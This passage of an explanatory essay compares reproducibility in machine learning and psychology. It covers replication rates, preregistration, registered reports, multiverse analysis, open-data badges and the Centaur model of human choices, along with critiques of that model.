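Models that scored 70% and 80% on the old images would score about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new ones, so a 10-point gap would grow to 11.1 points. The ranking barely changed. The leading model dropped to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, but both got 72.2% of the new images right, and AlexNet was 64th on both lists. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

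Much of the extra difficulty came from an error in the replication. The researchers had tried to match the old and new images by the share of workers who agreed that an image fitted its label. With a limited number of workers this share is noisy, and some new images got a high share by luck. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the shares again and corrected for the bias, which left only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained. If we select things for scoring high on a noisy measurement, they will tend to score lower the next time. This effect, called regression to the mean, also makes psychologists' effects shrink on replication.

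The rebuilt test is strong evidence that a decade of competition on ImageNet produced real progress in classifying photographs of that kind. It is weaker evidence of progress on very different images. Hullman and colleagues cite studies in which a model's results on one benchmark rarely carried over to another.

### How often do published findings hold up?

Psychologists have repeated many more published studies. The project that drew the most attention was *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). *Many Labs 2* (2018) tested each finding on about half of 125 groups of participants from 36 countries and territories. Another 2018 project, which Grens reported in *Latest Effort to Replicate Psych Studies Yields 62 Percent Success*, repeated experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister,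 Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) repeated social science experiments that had recruited people online. The newest figure comes from the psychology papers in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*.

| Project | Studies or findings repeated | Significant again, in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* | 100 | 36% |
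| *Many Labs 2* | 28 | 54% |
| The *Nature* and *Science* project | 21 | 62% |
| Holzmeister and colleagues | 26 | 54% |
| *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (psychology only) | 58 | 49% |

The table doesn't show a trend, because the projects chose their studies in different ways. Holzmeister and colleagues, for instance, had researchers bet on which of 41 experiments would replicate, then repeated the 12 the bettors trusted most, the 12 they trusted least and two chosen at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12, so experts can often tell which findings are doubtful.

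The effects also shrank. In the 58 psychology papers, the median correlation fell from 0.29 to 0.11, and the effects that Holzmeister and colleagues retested were on average 45% of their original size. We would expect this if researchers had run small studies and journals had mostly published the significant ones, but we can't tell from it which of the original findings were false. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, showed that with typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to decide.

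Other projects reanalysed the original data. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five people independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 claims, each taken from a different study. About 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite.

Even repeating a paper's original calculations, which should be easier, often fails to reproduce all its results. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes attempts to do this for 64 articles that a leading journal published in 2024 and 2025. The teams fully reproduced 58.2% of the articles when they started from the final, cleaned data, and 28.4% when they started from the raw data. Many of the failures probably came from missing material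 rather than wrong conclusions, since the raw data were fully available for fewer than half the articles.

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) reported trying to reproduce 255 papers published from 1984 to 2017. He wrote new code without looking at the original code, and generally counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims. He succeeded with 162 papers (63.5%). Success was unrelated to the year of publication, so he suggested that either there was no reproducibility crisis or it had lasted for decades. Papers that were easier to read were reproduced more often, but success was not significantly related to whether the original code had been released.

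Raff chose papers that interested him, and some of his failures may have been due to his own mistakes. His study also ends before the boom in large language models.

It would be wrong to conclude from Raff's 63.5% and psychology's 49% that machine learning is the more reliable field. Raff was checking whether a description was good enough to rebuild a method, whereas the psychologists were checking whether an effect appeared in new people. It makes more sense to group the projects by what the researchers changed:

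| What changed | Psychology and social science | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on purpose | Brodeur and colleagues repeated the calculations | Bjarnason and colleagues ran the same agents again |
| The analysis or the code | *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* | Raff rebuilt the methods |
| The sample | The five replication projects | Recht and colleagues collected new test images |

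Even results in the same row are measured differently. The replication projects count how many findings were significant again, while the ImageNet study measures how far accuracy fell and whether the models kept their ranking. Nobody has rebuilt a large random sample of machine learning's test sets, so the field has no equivalent of psychology's replication rate.

### Where the errors differ

Some errors that would ruin a psychologist's conclusion may do no harm in machine learning. If students who read a sad story donate more than other students but are also richer, the psychologist can't say that the story caused the larger donations. But a bank's model for detecting fraud can rely on purchases that merely tend to accompany fraud and still be useful as long as that pattern lasts.

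But crediting a higher score to a new training method is a causal claim. If researchers tune the new method carefully but not its rivals, the difference in tuning distorts the comparison just as the students' wealth does. So the contrast between predicting and explaining applies better to the models than to papers about how to build them.

The two fields also need different resources to check a result. The replications by Holzmeister and colleagues averaged 1,018 participants, about 3.5 times as many as the original experiments. In the large 2026 project, teams completed replications of 164 of the 1,500 eligible papers. In deep learning, Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts at software problems without recruiting anybody, although the agents processed more than 25 billion tokens.

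Many researchers still can't afford to train a large model again, though. Testing the same model again won't show whether it did well partly because of a lucky training run.

Researchers can also respond to a network's failures by changing the network. After people discovered that invisible changes to a photograph could make a network misclassify it, other researchers developed training methods that made networks more resistant to such changes. Hullman and colleagues call this a "cat and mouse" dynamic and think it may give machine learning an advantage over psychology in dealing with its reproducibility problems.

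This advantage helps more with building the next system than with correcting the published record. Making a network more resistant doesn't show whether earlier papers were right about why their methods worked. Someone also has to notice a failure before it can be fixed, and Hullman and colleagues point out that this may happen only after a system is in use and has harmed the people it affects.

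## Have psychology's reforms worked in machine learning?

Machine learning researchers have taken up replication more readily than preregistration, and there is little evidence so far that any of psychology's reforms has made their published results more reliable. Bell and Kampman recommended the reforms in 2021 partly because of the results in psychology, but some of those results look weaker in the original studies than in their summary.

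### Asking researchers what they do

One of the easiest proposals to carry out is an anonymous survey. Bell and Kampman cite one from 2012, in which over 2,000 psychologists at American universities answered questions about ten dubious practices. According to Bell and Kampman, 67% admitted to selective reporting and 54% to HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known"), which means finding an unexpected pattern and writing it up as if they had predicted it.

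In fact, fewer psychologists admitted to either. Between 46% and 50% said they had reported only the studies that "worked", and between 27% and 35% admitted to HARKing. The higher figures come from psychologists who had a reason to be honest, because the surveyors had promised to give more to charity if a scoring formula rated their answers as truthful. The figures of 67% and 54% are the surveyors' estimates of how many people had really done these things. They combined three numbers:

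estimate = ∛(a × g × a/h)

Here a is the share who admit to the practice, g is the average guess at the share of other psychologists who do it, and h is the average guess at the share of those who would admit it. Suppose 50% admit to a practice, and people guess that 60% of their colleagues do it and that 60% of those would admit it. Then a/h is 83%, and the estimate is about 63%. If psychologists are too cynical about each other, the estimate will be too high.

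The main survey also didn't distinguish between people who had done something once and people who did it routinely. In a smaller follow-up that asked about frequency, 64% of those who said yes chose "once or twice". Surveys elsewhere have produced very different numbers. About two-thirds of the American psychologists admitted leaving some of their measurements out of a paper, compared with 48% in an Italian repeat. The figure was below 10% in a German survey that used different wording and a different definition of prevalence.

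Bell and Kampman thought a survey like this would be easy to run in machine learning. So far, researchers have relied more on reading papers and listing what can go wrong. In *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) describe people who drop a rival method or a dataset after seeing the results, or try many versions of a benchmark until their method wins. They think most people do this without meaning to mislead. It is hard to tell from the finished papers how often this happens, so a survey would still be useful, even if its numbers depended heavily on the questions asked.

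### Hypotheses before results

Bell and Kampman want researchers to state a hypothesis and a falsifiable prediction before an experiment. In deep learning, HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) can mean trying several ideas on a benchmark and presenting the one that scored best as the original plan. A researcher can also choose the dataset or scoring rule after seeing the results. To rule this out, a hypothesis has to be fairly specific, for example that method A will train at least twice as fast as method B on a named collection of datasets.

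Lange and colleagues looked for stated hypotheses in 115 biostatistics papers published in 2023 and found them in only one. Biostatistics is a useful comparison because its researchers, like those in machine learning, invent methods and test them on data. Many authors wrote that their results were "as expected", so they seem to have had predictions but not to have recorded them, which makes the predictions easy to misremember once the results are in.

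The papers also didn't say whether their research was exploratory or confirmatory. In exploratory research, people look for patterns and form hypotheses, while in confirmatory research they test a hypothesis they chose beforehand, preferably on new data. Both are necessary, but a pattern found by exploring needs a further test before anyone relies on it, and readers who mistake it for a successful prediction will trust it too much.

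### Preregistration

Psychologists enforce this rule mainly through preregistration. Before collecting data, they post their hypotheses and their planned experiments and analysis on a public website, which time-stamps them. They can still change the plan, but anyone who compares it with the paper will notice.

Many psychologists now preregister their studies, but their plans sometimes leave choices open. In *When Things Don't Go According to Plan*, the Association for Psychological Science reports that the editors of its journal *Psychological Science* have begun to examine preregistered studies more closely for such choices. Hardwicke et al. (2024) found that transparency in psychology increased moderately between 2017 and 2022, but that researchers still widely neglected it.

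Preregistration could prevent some large errors in machine learning. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting how widely people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be right nearly 100% of the time, while a model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation. The first result sounds much better, but very few posts get ten reposts. If only one in a hundred did, a program that always answered "no" would be 99% accurate. A researcher who tried both models could easily publish only the first result.

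Hofman and colleagues designed a two-stage preregistration form for predictive modeling. Before training anything, researchers write down the question, the outcome, the data, the scoring rule and the older methods they will compare with. They can check the data for missing values beforehand, but not for relationships between the inputs and the outcome. They fill in the second part after choosing a final model and before trying it on the test data. Hofman and colleagues interviewed machine learning researchers who had used the form on a practice problem. Several of them might have overestimated their model's performance without it. This suggests that using the form can prevent real mistakes, though a small interview study can't show how much it would improve published papers.

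*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) is a recent example. It tested ideas from the physics of solids for making language models smaller. Before each pilot experiment, the researchers saved a plan in a public code repository, including the one score that would decide the outcome. They also kept a catalogue of every idea they tried, with the lessons from those they abandoned. They published their main result, which was negative for small language models.

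They also point out that preregistration doesn't prevent selective publication. A researcher can preregister ten experiments and publish only the one that worked. The ten plans are public, but someone has to look them up to notice that nine results are missing.

### Registered reports

Registered reports address the file-drawer problem, in which null results go unpublished, by having reviewers judge the question and the planned methods before there are any results. If the reviewers accept the plan, the journal will publish the paper whatever the researchers find. Bell and Kampman cite evidence that this has led psychologists to publish more null results. They thought the format would suit deep learning particularly well, because a reviewer can point out a flaw before the researchers pay for the computing.

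Machine learning researchers had already started to try pre-registration. After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, *The pre-registration experiment* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2020) invited people to submit papers without results to a NeurIPS workshop. It argued that reviewers paid too much attention to who had the best score, and that groups kept wasting time on ideas that others had tried without success and never reported.

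The results of the first workshop were encouraging. Its volume of finished papers, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contains 23 studies. NeurIPS (2020) accepted 1,898 papers for the main conference that year.

The second workshop went less well. Its website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, lists ten accepted proposals. Researchers had from late October 2021 until early May 2022 to finish their experiments. *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021), a page on the computer science publication database dblp, lists only three of the ten as published papers. The other researchers may have published elsewhere, run out of time or lost interest after a bad result. A promise to publish doesn't guarantee that researchers will finish. The database's index of the workshop series has no volume after 2021.

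Language technology researchers have also debated preregistration. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) provides preregistration questions for different kinds of study and argues for registered reports. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) compares the field with epidemiology, where researchers often analyse existing data. A plan is less convincing when the researchers may already know roughly what the data contain. On a popular benchmark, they may know how dozens of similar methods have scored.

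### Reporting every reasonable choice

A researcher who follows a plan perfectly learns only what happens under that plan. In a multiverse analysis, psychologists instead list all the reasonable choices for analysing their data, run every combination and report all the results. Bell and Kampman suggest doing the same with a network's settings.

Suppose a researcher compares a new training method with an old one. The researcher has three reasonable learning rates, two datasets and two ways to score the answers, exact match and partial credit. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 comparisons. The table gives invented results, as the new method's score minus the old method's, in points.

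| Learning rate | Dataset A, exact match | Dataset A, partial credit | Dataset B, exact match | Dataset B, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +1.8 | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Medium | +2.4 | +0.9 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| High | +0.7 | +0.2 | −1.1 | −1.6 |

The new method does better in seven of the twelve comparisons, and its average gain is 0.2 points. A paper that contained only the best result would report a gain of 2.4 points.

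Even if the two methods were equally good, the new one would almost certainly win at least one of the twelve comparisons. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, the chance of that would be 1 − (1/2)¹² ≈ 99.98%, so a single published win is hardly evidence when readers don't know about the other eleven comparisons. Seven or more wins wouldn't be impressive either, since the chance would be about 39%, but the chance of ten or more would be only about 2%. These figures are only rough guides because they assume independent comparisons, and two scores for the same answers are bound to be related.

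The new method wins all six comparisons on dataset A but only one on dataset B, a pattern that neither the total number of wins nor the 2.4-point gain shows. This suggests that the method may help with data like A, and the next step would be to find out how the two datasets differ.

Herrmann and colleagues describe a more extreme case from a real comparison of methods for predicting how long patients will survive. Almost any method, including a simple baseline, could rank in almost any position depending on the choice of datasets, scoring rule and way of averaging.

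Counting every combination equally can also mislead. Engineers who adopt a method normally tune the learning rate, so they don't care how it performs at a bad one. They want to know which method is better when both are tuned equally carefully. Averages over learning rates are more relevant to a researcher who claims that a method works in general.

Computation is a bigger obstacle than in psychology. A psychologist can usually rerun an analysis in seconds, but changing a learning rate means training the network again. The example needs 12 training runs to cover two methods, three learning rates and two datasets, while the second scoring rule adds almost no computation. Five more choices with two options each would turn the 12 comparisons into 384. Most researchers could not do even the original 12 runs for a large language model, though they could still vary the prompts and scoring of a trained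 model.

### Badges for open data

Journals can also reward researchers for sharing data. In 2014, *Psychological Science* began printing a badge on papers whose authors had put their data in a public repository. Bell and Kampman report that the share of papers with open data then rose from 3% to 39%.

*Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues, 2016) gives both figures, but 39% was the share in the last half-year studied. The average over the whole period with badges was 23%. In four comparison journals without badges, the share stayed at about 2% to 3%. Kidwell and colleagues judged the data complete for 83% of the papers with badges, compared with 39% of those that claimed to have data online but had no badge.

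This was an observational study of one journal, so something else there may have contributed to the increase. The best test so far is a randomised trial at a medical journal. In *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?*, Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett (2020) split 160 articles into two equal groups and offered authors in one group a badge for sharing their data. According to *Incentivising research data sharing*, a review of such schemes, the offer did not persuade authors to share data, and few did so in either group. *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics* reports that badges at a statistics journal raised data sharing by 7.6 percentage points but had no effect on code sharing.

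Open data don't guarantee that others can reproduce the reported numbers. The review also describes an attempt to reproduce 25 articles with badges from *Psychological Science*. The researchers reproduced nine without help and six more with the authors' help, but could not fully reproduce the other ten. The main problem was unclear descriptions of the analyses. *Novelty, Consistency, Transparency* mentions the further criticism that badges can become a goal in themselves. *Psychological Science* has since dropped badges.

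Machine learning researchers needed this reform less because many of them already shared code and data. Conferences had also introduced checklists that ask authors whether they have reported details such as their settings and the computing power they used. Bell and Kampman praised the checklists but noted that they were never binding.

Machine learning's closest equivalent to psychology's badges is now the "Reproducibility Certification" from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal whose reviewers are supposed to judge whether a paper is correct, not how important it seems. In May, TMLR (2026) gave one to a study by Yann LeCun and four colleagues on what makes certain planning systems succeed. Unlike psychology's badges, the certification recognises work on reproducibility itself, which reviewers elsewhere may dismiss as unoriginal.

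### Repeating other people's work

Bell and Kampman distinguish two kinds of reproducibility. A result is methodologically reproducible if researchers can get it again with methods as close as possible to the original ones, for instance by running the same code. It is inferentially reproducible if they can reach the same conclusion by independent means. Running the same code may not reveal a bug in it, because the bug is there in every run. Bell and Kampman therefore recommend that researchers try to repeat important machine learning results using only the paper, as Raff did.

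They based their proposal on the Many Labs projects, in which laboratories in many places repeated the same psychological experiments. If an effect appears in some laboratories and not in others, researchers can look for the reason. If it appears in hardly any, the failure is hard to blame on one careless team. They also suggested that conferences create a track for replications.

Joelle Pineau launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge in 2018. It began by inviting people to pick a paper, try to reproduce it and report what happened. Many participants were students, and the University of Amsterdam built a course around the challenge. *MLRC 2026*, NeurIPS's announcement of the eighth edition, makes the challenge an official track of the conference in Sydney from 6 to 13 December 2026. The organisers write that a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a success.

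The new status has limits. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment. Authors must first get their paper into TMLR, and it won't appear in the conference's proceedings. ECIR's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, from a European conference on search engines and related technology, is stricter about independence and doesn't accept studies in which researchers repeat their own experiments.

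The challenge also reveals less than Many Labs because usually only one team examines each paper. If that team can't reproduce the result, readers may not know whether the original researchers or the new team made the mistake. A closer equivalent to Many Labs would be ten groups each writing their own code for the same method. If all ten failed to get the published improvement, the paper's description of the method or its claim would very probably be at fault.

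Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) go further in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. They argue that reviewers inevitably let some misleading or wrong papers through, and that conferences have no reliable way to correct the record afterwards. Their sample submission criticises a paper that a leading conference had chosen for a talk in 2025. The new NeurIPS track meets part of this need, but its papers must be mainly about reproducibility. A critic who accepts a paper's numbers but thinks its conclusion doesn't follow might still have trouble finding somewhere to publish.

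### Is building a model too exploratory to preregister?

The most common objection to preregistration in machine learning is that nobody can plan a discovery. Bell and Kampman cite the statistician Steven MacEachern and the psychologist Trisha Van Zandt, who argued in 2019 that preregistration may not be useful for modelling. Modellers usually fit a model, look at where it goes wrong, change it, and repeat this many times. To list the changes in advance, they would have to know what was wrong with a model they hadn't built yet.

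Bell and Kampman accept much of this objection. They suggest that researchers preregister how they will search for good settings instead of the settings themselves, or explore freely first and then preregister a separate test of what they find. The second suggestion seems to meet the objection for anyone who has the resources to run another experiment, because it restricts only how people check a method, not how they invent it.

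Herrmann and colleagues would first change how experiments are labelled. They argue that most machine learning experiments are exploratory but are presented as confirmatory. Lange and colleagues think this is almost unavoidable when people test a method they have just invented. The inventors have no earlier results to plan from, and they know their own method better than its rivals. They have probably also used some of the same datasets while developing it. In 92% of the biostatistics papers, at least one of the methods tested was proposed in the same paper.

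On this view, the inventors' first test of a method wouldn't be confirmatory even if they preregistered it. Other people would have to run the confirmatory tests later. Herrmann and colleagues recommend that researchers who know the existing methods about equally well compare them, fixing the datasets and the analysis in advance. They also describe a proposal to evaluate statistical methods in phases, as in drug trials. The inventors first explain the idea and try it in a narrow setting. Researchers then test it more widely until they know when to use the method and when to avoid it.

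Bell and Kampman also wanted machine learning researchers to use more statistical hypothesis tests, but Herrmann and colleagues are much more sceptical of this. The usual tests assume a random sample from some population. Benchmark datasets aren't such a sample, so a p-value calculated from five of them doesn't show how a method will do on a sixth. Herrmann and colleagues warn that routinely adding tests to a badly designed comparison achieves very little, though they don't reject the tests altogether.

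For the same reason, they doubt that machine learning is ready for strictly confirmatory research. They cite two psychologists who have argued that their own field may not be mature enough for it. They recommend "rough" confirmation, with a fixed plan and fair comparisons but modest claims about where else the result will hold.

### Preregistering a vague theory

Some psychologists think their field's reformers have concentrated on the wrong problem. Bell and Kampman mention Klaus Oberauer and Stephan Lewandowsky, who wrote about a "theory crisis" in 2019, and Markus Eronen and Laura Bringmann, who did so in 2021. In this view, many findings fail to replicate partly because the theories behind them are weak. Such theories can explain a result once it is known but don't make definite predictions, so contradictory theories can coexist for decades.

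Preregistration does little to fix vague theories. A psychologist who preregisters the claim that sad stories increase donations, and then finds no effect, will leave an honest record but can still blame the story rather than the theory. A better theory would specify how sad a story has to be and roughly how much more people should give. The reforms still help, because it is hard to build a good theory on findings that aren't real. But a field could adopt all of them and still end up with a list of reliable effects that nobody can explain.

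A few theories in deep learning, such as scaling laws and the theory of how the best learning rate depends on network width, make numerical predictions precise enough to preregister. If those predictions were wrong, researchers would find it hard to explain the errors away.

More often, a paper's explanation is closer to the one about sad stories. Researchers say that a method works because it helps the network learn "better representations", an explanation that would fit almost any improvement. Bell and Kampman warn that experienced researchers can come to treat such intuitions as facts. To preregister a useful test, researchers would first have to say which representations should change, by how much, and on which tasks the improvement should disappear if their explanation is wrong.

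## What can psychology borrow from machine learning?

Machine learning researchers routinely test a model by having it predict data that played no part in building it. A vague theory can remain unrefuted through many preregistered studies, but it does badly on this kind of test. Some psychologists want to borrow the test. Others have also borrowed neural networks, either to measure how predictable people are or as possible explanations of how people think.

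### Predicting people the model has not seen

Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) argue in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* that psychologists should test their models on data the models were not fitted to. Psychologists often write that one thing "predicts" another when they have only fitted a regression to a sample and reported its R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the regression accounts for. The regression fits chance patterns in that sample as well as real ones, and the chance patterns will be different in the next sample.

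Suppose a researcher fits a regression to predict 50 people's exam marks from 20 other measurements of each person. The measurements are unrelated to one another, and each has a true correlation of 0.1 with the marks. On average, the regression will have an R² of 0.45 for the original 50 people, but 0.02 when the same equation is used to predict the marks of new people. With 200 people and five measurements that each correlate 0.4 with the marks, the averages are 0.32 for the original people and 0.30 for new ones. The original R² therefore overstates predictive accuracy most when there are many weak predictors and few people.

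A researcher who can't recruit a second sample can use cross-validation. This means splitting the sample into, say, five groups, fitting a regression to four of them and predicting the fifth, then repeating this until each group has been predicted once. Yarkoni and Westfall see p-hacking, or keeping whichever analysis gives a significant result, as another form of overfitting, because the researcher is fitting the choice of analysis to one sample.

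They also argue that psychologists should often put prediction ahead of explanation, partly because a model that is deliberately wrong can predict better than one that is right on average. The expected squared error of an estimate has two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the estimate is from the truth on average, and variance is how much it changes from sample to sample. In the earlier example of sad stories and donations, the true effect was 0.2 standard deviations and the standard error was 0.32. The ordinary estimate has no bias and a variance of 0.32² ≈ 0.10. If the psychologist halves every estimate, the average becomes 0.1 instead of 0.2, so the squared bias is 0.01. But the variance falls to 0.16² ≈ 0.026, so the total error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, falls to about 0.036, roughly a third of what it was. Halving would greatly increase the total error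 if the true effect were 2, so machine learning researchers usually use cross-validation to choose how much to shrink their estimates.

A good predictor can be a bad explanation. Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, gives the example of psychologists who draw networks of psychiatric symptoms, linking any two that seem directly related. They often use a method that shrinks weak links to zero, which helps the network hold up in new samples. But it tends to produce a network with few links even when most of the symptoms are related, especially in small samples. A psychologist who concludes that the disorder involves only a few links may have mistaken the method's assumption for a finding. Models that predict equally well can also suggest conflicting explanations.

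Del Giudice's warning applies to people who draw an explanation from a model they tuned for prediction. Psychologists who already have an explanation should still check whether it predicts anything about new people.

### Shared datasets

Psychologists usually design their own tasks and measures, so two theories of the same behaviour may never be tested on the same data. In *Putting Psychology to the Test*, Rocca and Yarkoni (2021) propose that psychologists adopt shared datasets and scoring rules, as machine learning researchers did with their common tasks.

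A reanalysis of two effects that had replicated in the first Many Labs project tested how well each effect predicted the responses of new people. In one experiment, people estimated the height of Mount Everest after seeing a number that was much too high or much too low. Which number they saw accounted for 57% of the variation in their estimates (R² = 0.57), and it predicted equally well for people whose data had not been used to fit the model. In the other, people said how likely they would be to go to a football game on a freezing day if they had paid for the ticket or received it free. R² was 0.02 in the original sample and −0.02 in new people, which means the predictions for new people were worse than guessing the average for everyone.

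Rocca and Yarkoni doubt that such a replication supports any theory. That seems too strict, since a theory may predict only that paying makes some difference on average, and even a tiny difference would then support it. But the result would not help a club predict which ticket holders will turn up.

A shared dataset should be large, varied and public, and its outcome measure needs construct validity, because any flaw in the measure will affect every study that uses it. Rocca and Yarkoni also prefer outcomes with practical importance. Their proposal is therefore better suited to occupational and educational psychology, where people already try to predict job performance and exam results, than to research on a small memory effect that matters only because two theories disagree about it. They acknowledge that rankings can favour groups with the most computing power.

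### How predictable are people?

Suppose a theory correctly predicts 60% of people's choices. The other 40% could be a failure of the theory, or people could be inconsistent. A neural network trained on many choices can help distinguish these possibilities. If it correctly predicts 75% of new people's choices, then people are at least that predictable, and the theory is missing something.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes a case in which researchers trained networks on 82.8 million moves from four-in-a-row games. By comparing the networks with a theory of how players plan ahead, the researchers found systematic failures in the theory that they couldn't have found in the raw data. However, few experiments produce close to that many choices.

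Centaur was an attempt to build one network that could do this job for many experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled data from 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Many of the experiments tested learning and decision-making, for example by having people choose repeatedly between two slot machines to find out which paid better. The researchers rewrote each participant's session as text and called the collection Psych-101.

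They then finetuned Meta's Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They left the original weights unchanged and trained additional ones equal to 0.15% of the total. They computed the loss only on the words that recorded people's choices, so the model learned to predict what a participant would do next and not how the instructions would continue. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

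Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. If a model gives probability p to the choice a person makes, its score for that choice is −ln p, so a lower score is better. The last column shows the constant probability that would produce each average score.

| Model | Average score | Equivalent probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
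| Cognitive models made for particular kinds of experiment | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments for which such a model existed. It also did better when the story in a familiar task was changed from spaceships to magic carpets.

The comparison somewhat favours Centaur. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists normally fit a cognitive model to each person separately. Binz and colleagues instead fitted the cognitive models with one set of parameters for everybody, whereas Centaur could pick up a person's habits from earlier choices in the session.

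Binz and colleagues also showed how to use Centaur to improve a theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. The researchers prompted another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its proposed explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this rule into a formal model and measured its fit with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The rule's AIC was 181.7 and Centaur's was 72.5.

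They then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had not. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So people seemed to consider the experts' reliability even when there was no tie. The researchers replaced the two-step rule with a weighted average of counting and following the best expert, and the AIC fell to 71.7. The new model matched Centaur but was simple enough to understand. The researchers chose this single experiment themselves, but it clearly shows what the method can do.

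### Does Centaur use the right information?

A network that predicts people's behaviour from irrelevant patterns would not be a reliable way to find what a theory is missing. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur relies on such patterns, using the four tasks where it had done best. They removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur should then have predicted badly, but it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. It also beat them on two tasks when the text contained only the person's previous choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat their choices. However, it did predict best with the original text.

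Ignoring an instruction to answer "J" isn't obviously a fault in a model trained to predict what people do, since the people it was predicting never saw that instruction. The result when the model was given only the previous choices is more worrying.

Oh and Gobet ran a broader test on eight smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101. They measured how much of what a model had learned survived when they removed part of the text:

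R = (ln k − score with the part removed) / (ln k − original score)

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the score from guessing. With two options, ln k is about 0.69. If a model's score worsens from 0.44 to 0.48, R is 0.21 / 0.25 = 0.84, so the model has kept 84% of its advantage over guessing. Across 27 experiments, the average R was also 0.84 without the instructions. It fell to −0.12 when the researchers also replaced details of what people saw and the results of their choices with vague phrases such as "some points".

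These models seem to depend heavily on the information participants had. But a score below zero means a model was confidently wrong, so the strange wording may have confused it as well as depriving it of information. Also, Oh and Gobet didn't run this test on Centaur itself.

Oh and Gobet trained 14 models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters. On new participants in the same experiments, size hardly mattered, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur. On 18 new experiments, the larger models did considerably better than the smaller ones, but only three of the 14 beat an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model that had no training on people's choices. They therefore recommend such trained models for estimating how predictable people are in the experiments covered by the training data, but not yet in other experiments.

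### Predicting a choice and behaving like a person

Researchers could save time and money by testing an experiment on a model before recruiting people. Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur this way, for example to find the design that produces the largest effect. To stand in for a participant, a model has to produce a whole series of choices, which is harder than predicting the next one.

Namazova and colleagues explain the difference with a game in which one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap after 50 rounds. People usually switch machines within several rounds. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right about nearly every choice of a person who switches once, but it will never switch when it plays by itself.

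When Centaur played the game, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end. Llama without the extra training was worse at predicting choices but switched more clearly. The choices the models had to predict came from a simple learning formula, not from people, so the test is better evidence of how Centaur plays than of how well it predicts human players.

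Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on a task from its training data, in which people explore more if they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Centaur didn't show this pattern. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored about as much as people did on the same task and earned similar rewards, but they had compared overall statistics. Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed with the number of rounds left, which is what psychologists designed the task to measure.

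The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found much larger differences. O'Grady (2025) reported for *Science* that Centaur recalled far more digits than people can and responded far faster. The technology blog ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025) quotes figures of up to 256 digits, compared with about seven for people, and response times of one millisecond. These tests went beyond the experiments Centaur was trained on, but researchers planning new experiments will often need to go beyond them too.

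Ordinary chatbots have a further disadvantage as substitutes. Oh and Gobet cite a 2026 study by Binz and others that found the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions, make it less like people.

### Networks as explanations of the mind

Binz and colleagues hope to turn Centaur into a unified theory of human cognition. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) reply in *Not Even Wrong* that it can't become one because it proposes no mechanism. They compare it with ACT-R and Soar, two long-running computer models of the mind that have explicit parts for memory and other functions. Neither model allows memories to become easier to recall over time. Centaur could learn to predict that pattern as readily as the real one if its training data contained it, so its success with real data is weaker evidence of how memory works.

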